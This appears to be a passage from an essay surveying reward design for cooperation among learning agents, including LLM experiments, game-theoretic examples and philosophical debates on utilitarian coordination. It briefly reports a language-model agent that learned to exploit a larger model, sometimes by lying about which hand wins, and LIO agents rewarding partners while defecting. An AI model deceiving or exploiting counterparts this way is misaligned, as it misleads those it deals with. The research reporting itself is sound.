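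The gifts count toward the cleaner's training reward, but they help its owner only if they stand for something the owner can use, such as money. Otherwise the owner has no more reason to accept them than to accept a utilitarian reward. LIO agents can also use gifts to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while it defected. Recipients in their experiments could not refuse a gift. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing such misuse is an open problem.

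The researchers also had to cap the gifts at a size that suited each game. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO agents cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma after a change in the scale of the payoffs, even though the reasons to defect were the same. Their alternative, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences in reward:

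1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. An agent with several neighbours uses the lowest difference.

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting against a cooperator, getting 4 points each round (T) while its partner averages 1 (S). The difference is 1 − 4 = −3, which lowers the defector's reward to 1 and raises the cooperator's to 4. Two cooperators still get 3 each (R), and two defectors still get 2 each (P). Cooperating is now better against both a cooperator (3 instead of 1) and a defector (4 instead of 2). Swapping T and S in this way works in every Prisoner's Dilemma because R is greater than S and T is greater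 than P. The result doesn't change if everyone's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in four games with up to 12 agents, changing the payoffs during training. Cooperation held up when payoffs grew to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, or rose in steps. It dipped briefly when payoffs oscillated close to zero. LIO performed well under all these changes in a four-player coin game but did much worse in the other games.

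But DRIVE relies on honest reports and offers no reward for honesty. A false response can penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by withholding its own reports, though a defector that does so may escape the penalty for a while. An owner who would refuse a utilitarian reward might also refuse to join a scheme that cuts its agent's reward from 4 points to 1.

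### Anticipating what others will learn

Agents can influence one another's learning without gifts, through their ordinary moves. In the method known as opponent shaping, an agent considers how its actions will change what its partner learns, which an independent learner ignores. If θ_1 and θ_2 are the two agents' policies, an ordinary learner tries to increase

V_1(θ_1, θ_2)

where V_1 is its own expected payoff. LOLA, an early shaping method from 2018, tries to increase

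V_1(θ_1, θ_2 + Δθ_2)

where Δθ_2 is the partner's next update, which depends partly on θ_1. An agent that defects today may thereby teach its partner to defect tomorrow, and LOLA counts that as a cost. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes how cooperation can result from extortion. The most profitable way to shape a partner that adapts quickly is to make cooperating its best reply while keeping the larger share of the payoffs. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperating.

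Weis and colleagues trained agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. In half of the games the partner was another learning agent, and in the other half it followed a fixed strategy drawn at random. The agents had to infer their partner's strategy from its moves, and they learned to cooperate with one another. They ended up defecting against each other if the researchers told them what kind of partner they had or trained them only against another learner. In a separate test, new agents learned to extort an adaptive agent with frozen parameters. When two of these extortioners then trained together, they became cooperative.

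*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many shaping methods need information that a competitor would probably keep private, such as its policy, rewards or learning rule. The researchers trained an update rule that, once deployed, uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It achieved the highest average score in a tournament of five games. But when the rule trained against itself, the researchers credited both agents with the average of their payoffs, which is half the total. The cooperation between its copies may therefore be partly due to a utilitarian reward.

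### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied opponent shaping to language models. They used three two-player games, each lasting 10 rounds:

- A Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, in which the actions are called A and B.
- Split No-Comm, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without speaking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values.
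- Trust-and-Split, in which the players exchange messages and then divide 10 coins. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The winning hand makes each coin worth 10 to its holder, and the losing hand makes it worth 1.

In both splitting games, the players claim items at the same time, and if they together claim more than there are, they share the items in proportion to their claims. If both claim all 10 coins in Trust-and-Split, they get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the player with the losing hand gives up the coins, the other gets 100. Both players can then average 50 over many rounds, but only if each gives up the coins when they have the losing hand.

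The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by rewarding each with its own payoff. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes a choice more likely if it led to better results than comparable attempts. Every model became greedy in every game, including models that had been fairly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma before training. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. One agent was trained against a fixed opponent, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand wins.

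They then tried Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is the amount by which its result exceeds what the agent could expect on average. Ordinary training strengthens or weakens an action according to the agent's own advantage, A_1(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A_1(t) + βγ A_2(t) × Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_1(k)

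where A_2(t) is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum is a record of how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most.

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and an action reduces the agent's return by 0.5 but raises its partner's by 1. If the agent's advantage in the only previous round was 2, the extra term is 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.62. Subtracting the agent's loss of 0.5 leaves 1.12, so training makes the generous action more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −2.12, so training makes the action less likely.

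For a utilitarian agent, the corresponding quantity is A_1(t) + A_2(t), which always gives the partner a weight of 1. Under Advantage Alignment, the weight depends on how well the agent has done so far and can become negative. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when it has done well itself and to retaliate when it has not.

Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way, partly against stored earlier versions of itself. For comparison in Trust-and-Split, they also trained greedy agents on their own payoffs and utilitarian agents on the sum. The payoffs below are averages per round over eight runs:

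| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Utilitarian | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Utilitarian | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

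These figures help test the adoption argument. Suppose two owners can each choose a greedy or a utilitarian agent. If the other owner chooses a utilitarian agent, a greedy one earns slightly more (50.6 instead of 49.9), and if the other owner chooses a greedy agent, it earns much more (27.5 instead of 17.5). The owners are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both have reason to choose greedy agents.

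Owners choosing between greedy agents and Advantage Alignment are in a Stag Hunt. If the rival uses Advantage Alignment, an owner earns 41.6 by using it too and 30.0 with a greedy agent. If the rival's agent is greedy, the owner loses only about 1 point by using Advantage Alignment. Advantage Alignment produces a lower total than two utilitarian agents would, but owners have much less reason to abandon it.

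The results in Split No-Comm were similar. Two Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 points each, about 86% of the maximum, while two greedy agents averaged 82.5. Against a greedy agent, an Advantage Alignment agent got 82.0 points and the greedy agent got 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator got 68.3 and the greedy agent got 141.7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with cooperators and lost out to defectors only in the first round. New selfish agents trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

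Training was unreliable, however. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. The overall average was 41.6 points, so the other six runs must have averaged about 46. The method failed in all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. They tested only two-player games.

Training also requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its payoffs, though the finished agent does not need them. A firm can avoid needing a competitor's data by training its agent against copies of itself, as the researchers did, but the firm then has to guess what its competitors value.

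### Reputation among strangers

Reciprocity and shaping work best when the same agents keep meeting. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, found that direct experience alone could not sustain cooperation among learning agents, particularly in large populations. Letting even one other agent observe each game made a large difference to cooperation.

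Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied public reputations among 500 Q-learners. In each round the agents met random partners for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing only their own reputation and their partner's. A central system then updated every agent's reputation as good or bad under one of several norms:

| Norm | How an agent earns a good reputation | Result |
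|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Doing anything except defecting against a good partner | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Cooperating with any partner | Mutual defection |
| Shunning | Cooperating with a good partner | Mutual defection |

The norms that succeeded let an agent defect against a partner with a bad reputation without damaging its own reputation. Image Score and Shunning probably failed because they don't allow this. Under Image Score, an agent gets a bad reputation for refusing to help a defector. Under Shunning, an agent gets one whenever it meets a partner with a bad reputation, whatever it chooses to do.

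Simple Standing resembles the deontological reward of Tennant and colleagues, which penalises defection against a partner that has cooperated. Under Simple Standing, though, the penalty comes from how future partners treat the agent, so its reward does not need to change.

Even a good norm doesn't guarantee cooperation. At first, agents that respond to reputation compete with agents that always defect, and the population moves quickly towards cooperation only once enough agents respond to reputation. Stern Judging needs fewer such agents than Simple Standing. The outcome also depends on the learning algorithm, because agents have to learn the long-term value of a good reputation before defectors take over. Chiva Gil's system was centralised and judged single moves. Extending it to longer games and possibly dishonest gossip is future work.

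### Judging success by the total

Most of these researchers still define or measure cooperation by the total. Lerer and Peysakhovich train their cooperative policy on the sum of payoffs, though they note that players in asymmetrical positions may need a different objective. Yang and colleagues judge LIO by the agents' combined payoffs, and Altmann and colleagues call the sum of payoffs the "utilitarian metric". They disagree with utilitarian reward design mainly about what to reward each agent for, not about which outcomes are best.

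The total score can be a misleading test of whether an agent protects its owner. In Trust-and-Split, a utilitarian agent and a greedy one together earn 68.1 points, while an Advantage Alignment agent and a greedy one earn only 56.2. But an owner facing a greedy rival would prefer the second pairing, because the Advantage Alignment agent gets 26.2 points for its owner and the utilitarian agent gets 17.5.

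## Do agents who all maximise the total reach the highest total?

Greedy agents in Trust-and-Split miss the highest total because each one earns more by claiming coins that are worth more to the other. Utilitarian agents all receive the same reward, so they have no such conflict, and the outcome with the highest total is always an equilibrium for them. But they may also have worse equilibria, where no agent can raise the total by changing only its own action, even though the agents could raise it by changing together.

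### Whiff and Poof

The standard example comes from Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and must decide whether to push it. Neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers are the overall value of what results:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

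Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, so he did the best thing open to him, and so did Poof. Both have satisfied act utilitarianism, yet the total is 4 units below the highest possible. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" in cases like this, because everyone can satisfy it in more than one way, and the results differ in value.

Regan argues that act utilitarianism doesn't explain why it is obvious that both agents should push, since they also satisfy the theory when neither pushes. Under the theory, whether Whiff should push depends on how likely Poof is to push. If Poof pushes with probability p, pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push when p is more than 3/8. If each agent thinks the other's chance of pushing is below 3/8, neither will push, and each will find that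 the other behaved as expected.

Regan believes that many ordinary problems have this structure, including paying taxes and saving resources in a shortage.

### When a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a coordination problem

In the three games of Tennant and colleagues, cooperating was a utilitarian agent's best reply to anything its partner did. With other payoffs, even a Prisoner's Dilemma can leave utilitarian agents with a coordination problem:

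| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Equilibria for utilitarian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 8 | 5 | 6 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
| 10, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 | One cooperates and the other defects |

In the first game, a utilitarian agent should cooperate with a cooperator, because the total is then 8 instead of 5. It should defect against a defector, for a total of 6 instead of 5, because cooperating would lower its own payoff by 3 points and raise its partner's by only 2. An agent would cooperate with a defector only if it weighted its partner's payoff at least 1.5 times as heavily as its own.

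Two learning agents could still avoid mutual defection. Against a partner that moves at random, a utilitarian agent averages 6.5 points for cooperating and 5.5 for defecting. More generally, in a symmetric two-player game, cooperating averages (2R + S + T) / 2 and defecting averages (S + T + 2P) / 2, so cooperating averages more whenever R is greater than P. A long random phase at the start of training, like the one Tennant and colleagues used, therefore favours cooperation even in games where mutual defection is an equilibrium.

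In the second game, the total is highest when one agent gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Utilitarian agents have no reason to object to that, but they have to settle which of them cooperates and gets nothing. If both cooperate, the total falls to 6, and if neither does, it falls to 2. If the agents are identical, play only once and have nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is each cooperate with probability 2/3, which gives an average total of about 7.3.

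If the game repeats, the agents can take turns defecting, for a total of 10 in every round and an average of 5 each. They still need a way to decide who defects first. A chance difference in an early round would be enough, or a rule that the agent with the lower serial number goes first.

### Larger hunting parties

Coordination gets harder as groups grow. Suppose n agents can each hunt a stag or take a safe option worth 2 points. If all of them hunt, they get 5 points each. If any agent takes the safe option, those who hunted get nothing.

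Let q be the probability that each of the others hunts, independently of the rest. The chance that they all hunt is q^(n−1). A selfish agent compares an expected 5q^(n−1) points for hunting with a certain 2, so it hunts when

q^(n−1) > 2/5

A utilitarian agent counts the whole group's 5n points if the hunt succeeds. If it fails, the agent's decision to hunt has cost the group only the 2 points it could have collected itself, because the others get the same either way. It therefore hunts when 5n × q^(n−1) is more than 2, or

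q^(n−1) > 2/(5n)

The table gives the smallest q at which each kind of agent is willing to hunt:

| Group size | Selfish agent | Utilitarian agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The utilitarian reward helps at every group size. But the benefit of a successful hunt grows only in proportion to the size of the group, while the chance that everyone hunts falls much faster. If each of the others has a 50% chance of hunting, selfish agents hunt only in pairs, and utilitarian agents hunt in groups of up to four. In a group of five, utilitarian agents all take the safe option and get a total of 10, when hunting together would have given them 25.

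The random phase of training, which favours cooperation between two agents, would teach five utilitarian hunters not to hunt. When the other four act at random, hunting adds an average of about 1.6 points to the total, while staying behind adds 2. The hunters would then have to discover the better outcome later, when few of them were still trying to hunt.

### Agents that learn to hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested this with learning agents. They rewarded an agent with

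(1 − α) × its own payoff + α × its partner's payoff

The agent is selfish at α = 0, and at α = 0.5, termed "fully prosocial", it ranks outcomes as a utilitarian agent does.

They proved that raising α for either player in a two-player Stag Hunt widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. They also proved that hunting together becomes the only stable result if even one player's α is high enough, though the level needed can be above 0.5. In their first experiment, two agents who hunted together got 2 points each, an agent that foraged got 1 whatever its partner did, and the researchers varied the payoff for hunting alone. Hunting alone never helped the partner, so joint foraging remained an equilibrium for utilitarian agents.

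The utilitarian reward still makes a large difference here. If hunting alone earns −2, a selfish agent must be at least 75% confident that its partner will hunt, while a utilitarian agent needs only 37.5% confidence. The utilitarian threshold is half the selfish one for any penalty, so it never reaches 50%. A utilitarian agent therefore always does better by hunting when its partner moves at random.

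In the experiment, selfish pairs often failed to hunt together when hunting alone carried a large penalty. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed success. Once one agent hunts reliably, its selfish partner also gets more reward by hunting. An owner who controls only one of the agents can therefore gain from making it prosocial, unlike in games where greedy agents exploit utilitarian ones.

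Making one agent prosocial helped less reliably in groups of five. When a central agent played a Stag Hunt with each of the other four, making that agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt. But when every agent played with every other, one prosocial agent had little influence.

Prosocial agents did worst in the weak-link game. Each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets

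A × (the lowest effort in the group) − its own effort

where A is a multiplier. The best outcome is for everyone to choose 5, but the agents coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial and A was high. If everyone is choosing the same low effort, an agent that tries harder alone pays for it and raises nobody's payoff. Random exploration rarely helps either, because the chance that four random players all choose 5 is 1 in 1,296. Against such players, even an agent rewarded with the total would gain from raising its effort from 4 to 5 only if A were about 260 or more.

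In the weak-link test, however, each prosocial agent's reward combined its own payoff with the group's average payoff. This was not the full utilitarian reward, because it gave the agent's own payoff more weight than anyone else's. The result shows that some concern for others may not be enough to reach the highest total, and the arithmetic suggests that rewarding each agent with the full total would often fail too.

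Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of neural networks on longer games. In Harvest (not the apple-picking game of the same name), an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent was enough to improve results here, because an agent that waits makes it easy for its partner to learn to wait.

In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chases the nearest agent and injures it unless both agents step on the stag together, which gives them 5 points each. During early random play, the agent being chased usually meets the stag alone and learns to avoid it. Two prosocial agents did somewhat better, since each also had a reason to save its partner from injury. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they almost never caught it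 together by chance and so were rarely rewarded for doing so.

### When concern for others lowers the total

Utilitarian agents that always find the best equilibrium cannot do worse than selfish ones. But if they can get stuck in a worse equilibrium, a selfish reward may produce a higher total. Suppose two neighbouring farmers each decide whether to dig a drain. If both dig, they get 5 each. If neither digs, they get 2 each. If only one digs, the water runs onto the other's field, so the digger gets 3 and the neighbour gets nothing.

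A selfish farmer digs whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2. Two selfish farmers therefore reach the best total, 10. A utilitarian farmer who expects the neighbour not to dig also refrains, because digging would lower the total from 4 to 3. Two utilitarian farmers can therefore stay at 4 indefinitely, each unwilling to flood the other. If each farmer weighted the other's payoff less than half as much as their own, both would dig.

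Partial concern for others can also do harm when the agents face no coordination problem at all. Suppose Ann first decides whether to work, and if she doesn't, Ben decides whether to support her:

| Outcome | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann works | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Ann does not work and Ben supports her | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Ann does not work and Ben refuses | 0 | 10 | 10 |

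If both are selfish, Ann works because Ben would refuse to support her. She also works if both are utilitarian, because the total is higher when she does, even though Ben would support her if she didn't. If each instead weights the other's payoff at 1/2, Ben's reward is 10.5 for supporting Ann and 10 for refusing, so he would support her. Ann's reward is then 10.5 for not working and 10 for working, so she doesn't work. The total is 14, lower than when both are selfish or both are utilitarian.

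A designer therefore can't assume that giving selfish agents some concern for total utility will bring them closer to the best outcome. Ben's generosity removes Ann's incentive to work before her concern for him is strong enough to replace it.

### Why separate acts are not enough

Act utilitarianism fails for Whiff and Poof, and Regan proves that a large class of theories must fail in the same way. He wants a theory to be "adaptable", meaning that the agents who follow it, however many there are, achieve the best result they can as a group given what everyone else does. No theory can be adaptable if it judges agents only by which acts they perform, such as pushing or not pushing, even if it lets the right act depend on what others do.

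The proof supposes that some theory of this kind is adaptable and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose Poof does not push. The theory must permit Whiff at least one of his two acts.
2. Any act it permits must be the best one open to Whiff in that situation, because a group has not done its best if one member could improve the result alone. The theory therefore permits only not pushing.
3. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, the theory permits Poof only not to push.
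4. So if neither pushes, both have followed the theory. Together they have achieved 6 when they could have achieved 10, so the theory isn't adaptable after all.

Designers face the same choice when they reward agents for combinations of acts. Suppose an agent's partner does not push. If the agent earns a higher reward by not pushing either, the two can get stuck at a total of 6. If it earns a higher reward by pushing, they will not get stuck there, but an agent whose partner never pushes will produce a total of 0 instead of 6. A simple reward for cooperating has this second weakness. No reward based only on which buttons the agents push can avoid both problems.

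### Sharing credit and choosing the best equilibrium

One proposed repair, suggested by the philosopher Peter Singer and others, is to credit each participant with a share of what the group achieves instead of the difference that participant makes. Regan shows that this can lead to bad choices. Suppose 60 of 100 people must take part to produce a benefit, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit of good alone. If the benefit is worth 110 units and 99 people are already taking part, the last person's share would be 1.1 units, so that person joins even though their help adds nothing. If the benefit is worth 50 units and exactly 59 people are taking part, the next person's share would be about 0.83 units, so that person stays out even though joining would secure all 50.

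Another approach keeps the consequences the same and adds a principle for choosing between equilibria. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, uses an example of two footballers to explain the dispute. One is about to pass to the other, and both must go the same way. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring, and if both go right, they have an 11% chance. Otherwise they have no chance. The philosopher David Hodgson had used a game of this form in 1967 to argue that act utilitarians have no decisive reason to choose the better option.

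In Sugden's version, a coach tells both players to go right because that gives the team the best chance. One player objects that going right is good only if his teammate does too, and that the coach's advice gives his teammate no more reason to go right than it gives him. The coach has told them what they should do together, but the player wants to know what he should do given what he expects his teammate to do.

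The philosopher David Gauthier replied to Hodgson in 1975 with a Principle of Coordination. Under this principle, if one equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any other, and better for someone, each player should do their part in it. Gauthier considered this a natural completion of act utilitarianism. Sugden disagrees, because the principle prescribes how players should maximise utility collectively, whereas act utilitarianism requires each player to maximise it given what the others will do. An individual maximiser needs a reason to expect the others to follow the principle, and the principle itself can't provide one.

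Sugden's objection matters much less for a designer who programs both footballers, because the designer can install the principle in both without deriving it from individual rationality. The principle also suits utilitarian agents unusually well, since they share a single reward and so always agree on which equilibrium is better. But it requires them to know the payoffs, which agents that learn by trial and error usually don't at first. It also gives no answer when two equilibria are equally good, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma where one agent must be sacrificed.

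Agents can break ties using information unrelated to payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out. In Gauthier's example, two people have arranged to meet off a train in London, then realise that trains arrive at two stations at the same time. If both know that one line is busier, they can both choose its station, even though neither cares which station they use. Programs can use serial numbers or the order of options in the same way, if they all receive the same labels.

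### Deliberation and rules

Agents might also try to reach the better outcome through dynamic deliberation, in which each agent calculates the expected utility of its options, shifts towards the better one, and recalculates given what the others are likely to do as they deliberate too. *Act utilitarianism and dynamic deliberation* (1994) concludes that this does not give act utilitarians what they need in coordination problems, and that its failure points towards some form of rule utilitarianism.

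In Regan's example, if Whiff and Poof both begin with a 30% chance of pushing, not pushing has the higher expected value (4.2 compared with 3), so both become less likely to push, and each new calculation strengthens the case for not pushing. If both begin at 40%, the same process leads them to push. Learning agents face a similar problem, but their starting point depends on early experience instead of prior beliefs.

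Rule utilitarianism avoids this dependence on expectations because each agent follows the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it, so both footballers go right. The 2023 experiment gives this approach some support, since a direct reward for cooperating worked more reliably than rewarding the total when agents explored little. But an agent that follows such a rule whatever its partner does will keep pushing beside a partner that never pushes. A more detailed rule could allow an exception here, but if the exception applies whenever the other agent doesn't push, both agents can use it at once and end up back at 6.

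### Finding out who will cooperate

Regan responds to his own proof with co-operative utilitarianism, a theory that judges how agents decide as well as what they do. An agent following it first identifies everyone who is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. It then does its part in the best plan the group can carry out, given how agents outside the group will behave.

If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure, each recognises the other as a cooperator and both push. If Poof refuses to push for a reason unrelated to the procedure, Whiff identifies him as a non-cooperator and doesn't push either, for a total of 6. Two agents that fail to push out of habit no longer satisfy the theory, because they have skipped the first step.

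The definition of a cooperator can seem circular, because Whiff counts as one only if he is willing to cooperate with cooperators, and whether Poof is one depends on Poof's view of Whiff. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed an earlier proposal of this kind as circular or self-contradictory. Regan argues that the idea is logically sound and that no theory can do better, though he concedes that his own theory has a defect.

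Co-operative utilitarianism would be hard to turn into a reward for actions, because two agents can perform the same action after following different procedures. A designer would have to build the procedure into the agents or test for it separately. Copies of one program could identify themselves to each other with a shared code. Agents from different firms would need a way to verify that the others will do their part, and an agent's own claim to be co-operative would not be enough.

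Other philosophers keep the standard for actions and add a requirement about dispositions. *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem* discusses several versions of this idea.

 

In the paper's main example, two voters both choose a mediocre candidate over a better one. A split vote would be worse than electing the mediocre candidate, so neither voter could have improved the result alone. Under the proposed solution, each voter is still at fault for being uncooperative, because each would have chosen the mediocre candidate even if the other had voted for the better one.

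The paper then changes the case so that the machines cannot accept a split vote. Each voter would now have supported the better candidate if the other had, so neither is uncooperative, but they still elect the wrong person. Learning agents can fail in much the same way. Two agents that always copy each other's previous move are both ready to cooperate, but if both start by defecting, they will keep defecting.

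Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, develops multi-agent consequentialism, a theory that uses game theory to extend act consequentialism to groups. He asks whether people who each do what is morally right are guaranteed to produce the best results they could produce together. He argues that under an improved theory this guarantee can hold for a broad class of cases but must fail for another important class, and that consequentialists can accept this.

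### The Altruist's Dilemma

The footballers would solve their problem if each assumed the other was equally likely to go either way, since going right would then have the higher expected value. Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* describes a case in which the same assumption leads everyone to the worse outcome. Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible, asks an organisation for advice. It tells him that political reform would be extremely valuable but needs many supporters, so he should earn money and donate it instead. Henry then realises that many equally committed graduates have received the same advice, and that together they could have achieved the reform.

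For example, suppose there are 100 graduates, each of whom can do 1 unit of good by donating, and reform is worth 1,000 units but needs at least 70 graduates to join. If Henry assumes that each of the others has a 50% chance of joining, his own participation matters only if exactly 69 of them join, which has a chance of about 1 in 31,000. Joining therefore has an expected value of about 0.03 units, compared with 1 for donating. If all 100 reason this way, they do 100 units of good instead of 1,000.

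Hayward argues that Henry also has "team reasons" to do his part in the best thing the graduates can do together. But those reasons are a good guide only if enough of the others act on them too, so the graduates must coordinate on which kind of reason to follow. Hayward concludes that utilitarian morality contains both kinds and that neither always takes priority. In practice, he proposes encouraging habits such as solidarity, and reforming laws and institutions, so that people can count on one another to cooperate. Cooperating is then also the best choice for each individual.

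Hayward rules out the simplest solution, in which the organisation tells everyone to pursue reform, because his graduates follow advice only if they can see for themselves that it is rational. He allows that it might work on blindly obedient followers, and programs trained by one designer are much closer to those than to Henry. A designer who knows the best outcome can train all the agents to produce it, which largely removes the philosophical problem. The problem remains when the designer doesn't know the best outcome, or when different designers train their agents separately.

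### Testing coordination in learning agents

Existing experiments do not show how often the full utilitarian reward fails for this reason. The games of Tennant and colleagues gave utilitarian agents no coordination problem, and Peysakhovich and Lerer's groups of five learned from a weaker reward. In more complicated games such as Cleanup, a low total could mean that the agents are stuck in a poor equilibrium, or that they have not learned what their actions do.

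A better test would start with the n-person Stag Hunt, where the best outcome and all the equilibria are known. Researchers could train selfish and utilitarian agents with the same algorithm in groups of two to ten, varying the amount of early random play and the penalty for a failed hunt. If the arithmetic above is a good guide, utilitarian agents that begin with random moves should succeed in groups of up to four and start to fail at five. Other groups could receive a reward for hunting, or a way to signal their intentions before each round, to see which remedy works better.

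When a group settles on the safe option, researchers could make all its agents hunt for a few hundred rounds while still learning, then let them choose freely again. If the agents keep hunting, they had earlier failed to coordinate, and a signal or a better start to training might have prevented this. If they return to the safe option, they probably didn't learn the value of hunting even from experience, and the learning algorithm would need to be improved first. Researchers could also mix agents from different successful groups. In the Stag Hunt, these agents should work well together. But in a game where the highest total requires sacrificing one agent, two agents that had each learned to defect while a partner cooperated would both defect, and the total would fall from 10 to 2.

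## How do utilitarian agents fare among agents with other aims?

Utilitarian agents may fail to coordinate with each other, but they agree about which outcome is best. Selfish agents have a different aim, and in the 2023 experiment they exploited utilitarian agents in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Longer training would not have protected the utilitarian agents, because the total payoff is 5 when they cooperate with a defector and only 4 when they defect in return.

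### When retaliation raises the total

A utilitarian agent that looks further ahead may still have reason to retaliate, if doing so changes how its partner plays later. Suppose the partner has been defecting, and the agent defects for one round. That lowers the total by 1. If the partner then cooperates for good, the total is 6 in every later round instead of 5. At a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth

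0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9

So if p is the chance of converting the partner, retaliating is worthwhile when 9p is more than 1, or when p is above 1/9 (about 11%). In the Volunteer's Dilemma, p has to be above 5/9, because a round of mutual defection loses 5 points and a converted partner adds only 1 point per round.

One round of defection is probably too mild a punishment to convert a selfish partner that can make the same calculation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects once, and again during the punishment, gets 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 points over the two rounds, while cooperating in both would have earned it 5.7. If the punishment lasts two rounds, the partner does better by cooperating, which earns it 8.13 points over three rounds, compared with 7.42 for defecting throughout. But two rounds of retaliation reduce total utility by 1.9 points, and the later gains are now worth only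 8.1, so the agent needs about a 23% chance of converting the partner for retaliation to be worthwhile. Even when success is certain, more than six rounds of retaliation lose more utility than they gain.

Independent learners are likely to miss the long-term effects of their actions on other agents. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) explain in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* that the return on an action depends partly on what the other agents learn from it. An agent can hardly account for this without knowing when and how the others are learning. When a utilitarian Q-learner retaliates, its reward drops at once. If its partner becomes more cooperative hundreds of rounds later, the learner credits its actions at that time instead of the earlier retaliation.

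Whether retaliation is worthwhile also depends on how quickly the partner learns. The agents in the 2023 experiment corrected only 1% of the error in a Q-value at each update, so six updates would correct less than 6% of it. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a utilitarian agent that understood its partner's learning algorithm perfectly might therefore tolerate defection. At 0.99, up to 68 rounds of retaliation would be worthwhile if success were certain.

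Concern for others can also make an agent's threats less believable, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark argued about altruism in 1988. A selfish agent's threat to defect against a defector is believable because carrying it out raises the agent's own payoff from 1 to 2. Carrying out the same threat lowers a utilitarian agent's immediate reward from 5 to 4, so a selfish partner that knows this can keep defecting and wait for the agent to give up. A designer can make the threat believable by programming retaliation as a fixed rule, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did, but the agent will then sometimes lower total utility for no benefit.

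### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

Utilitarian agents might do better if they could avoid defectors. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put agents in populations of 16 and let them choose their partners. They used nine types of agent. The selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents came from the 2023 experiment, and the other four had the opposite of a moral reward:

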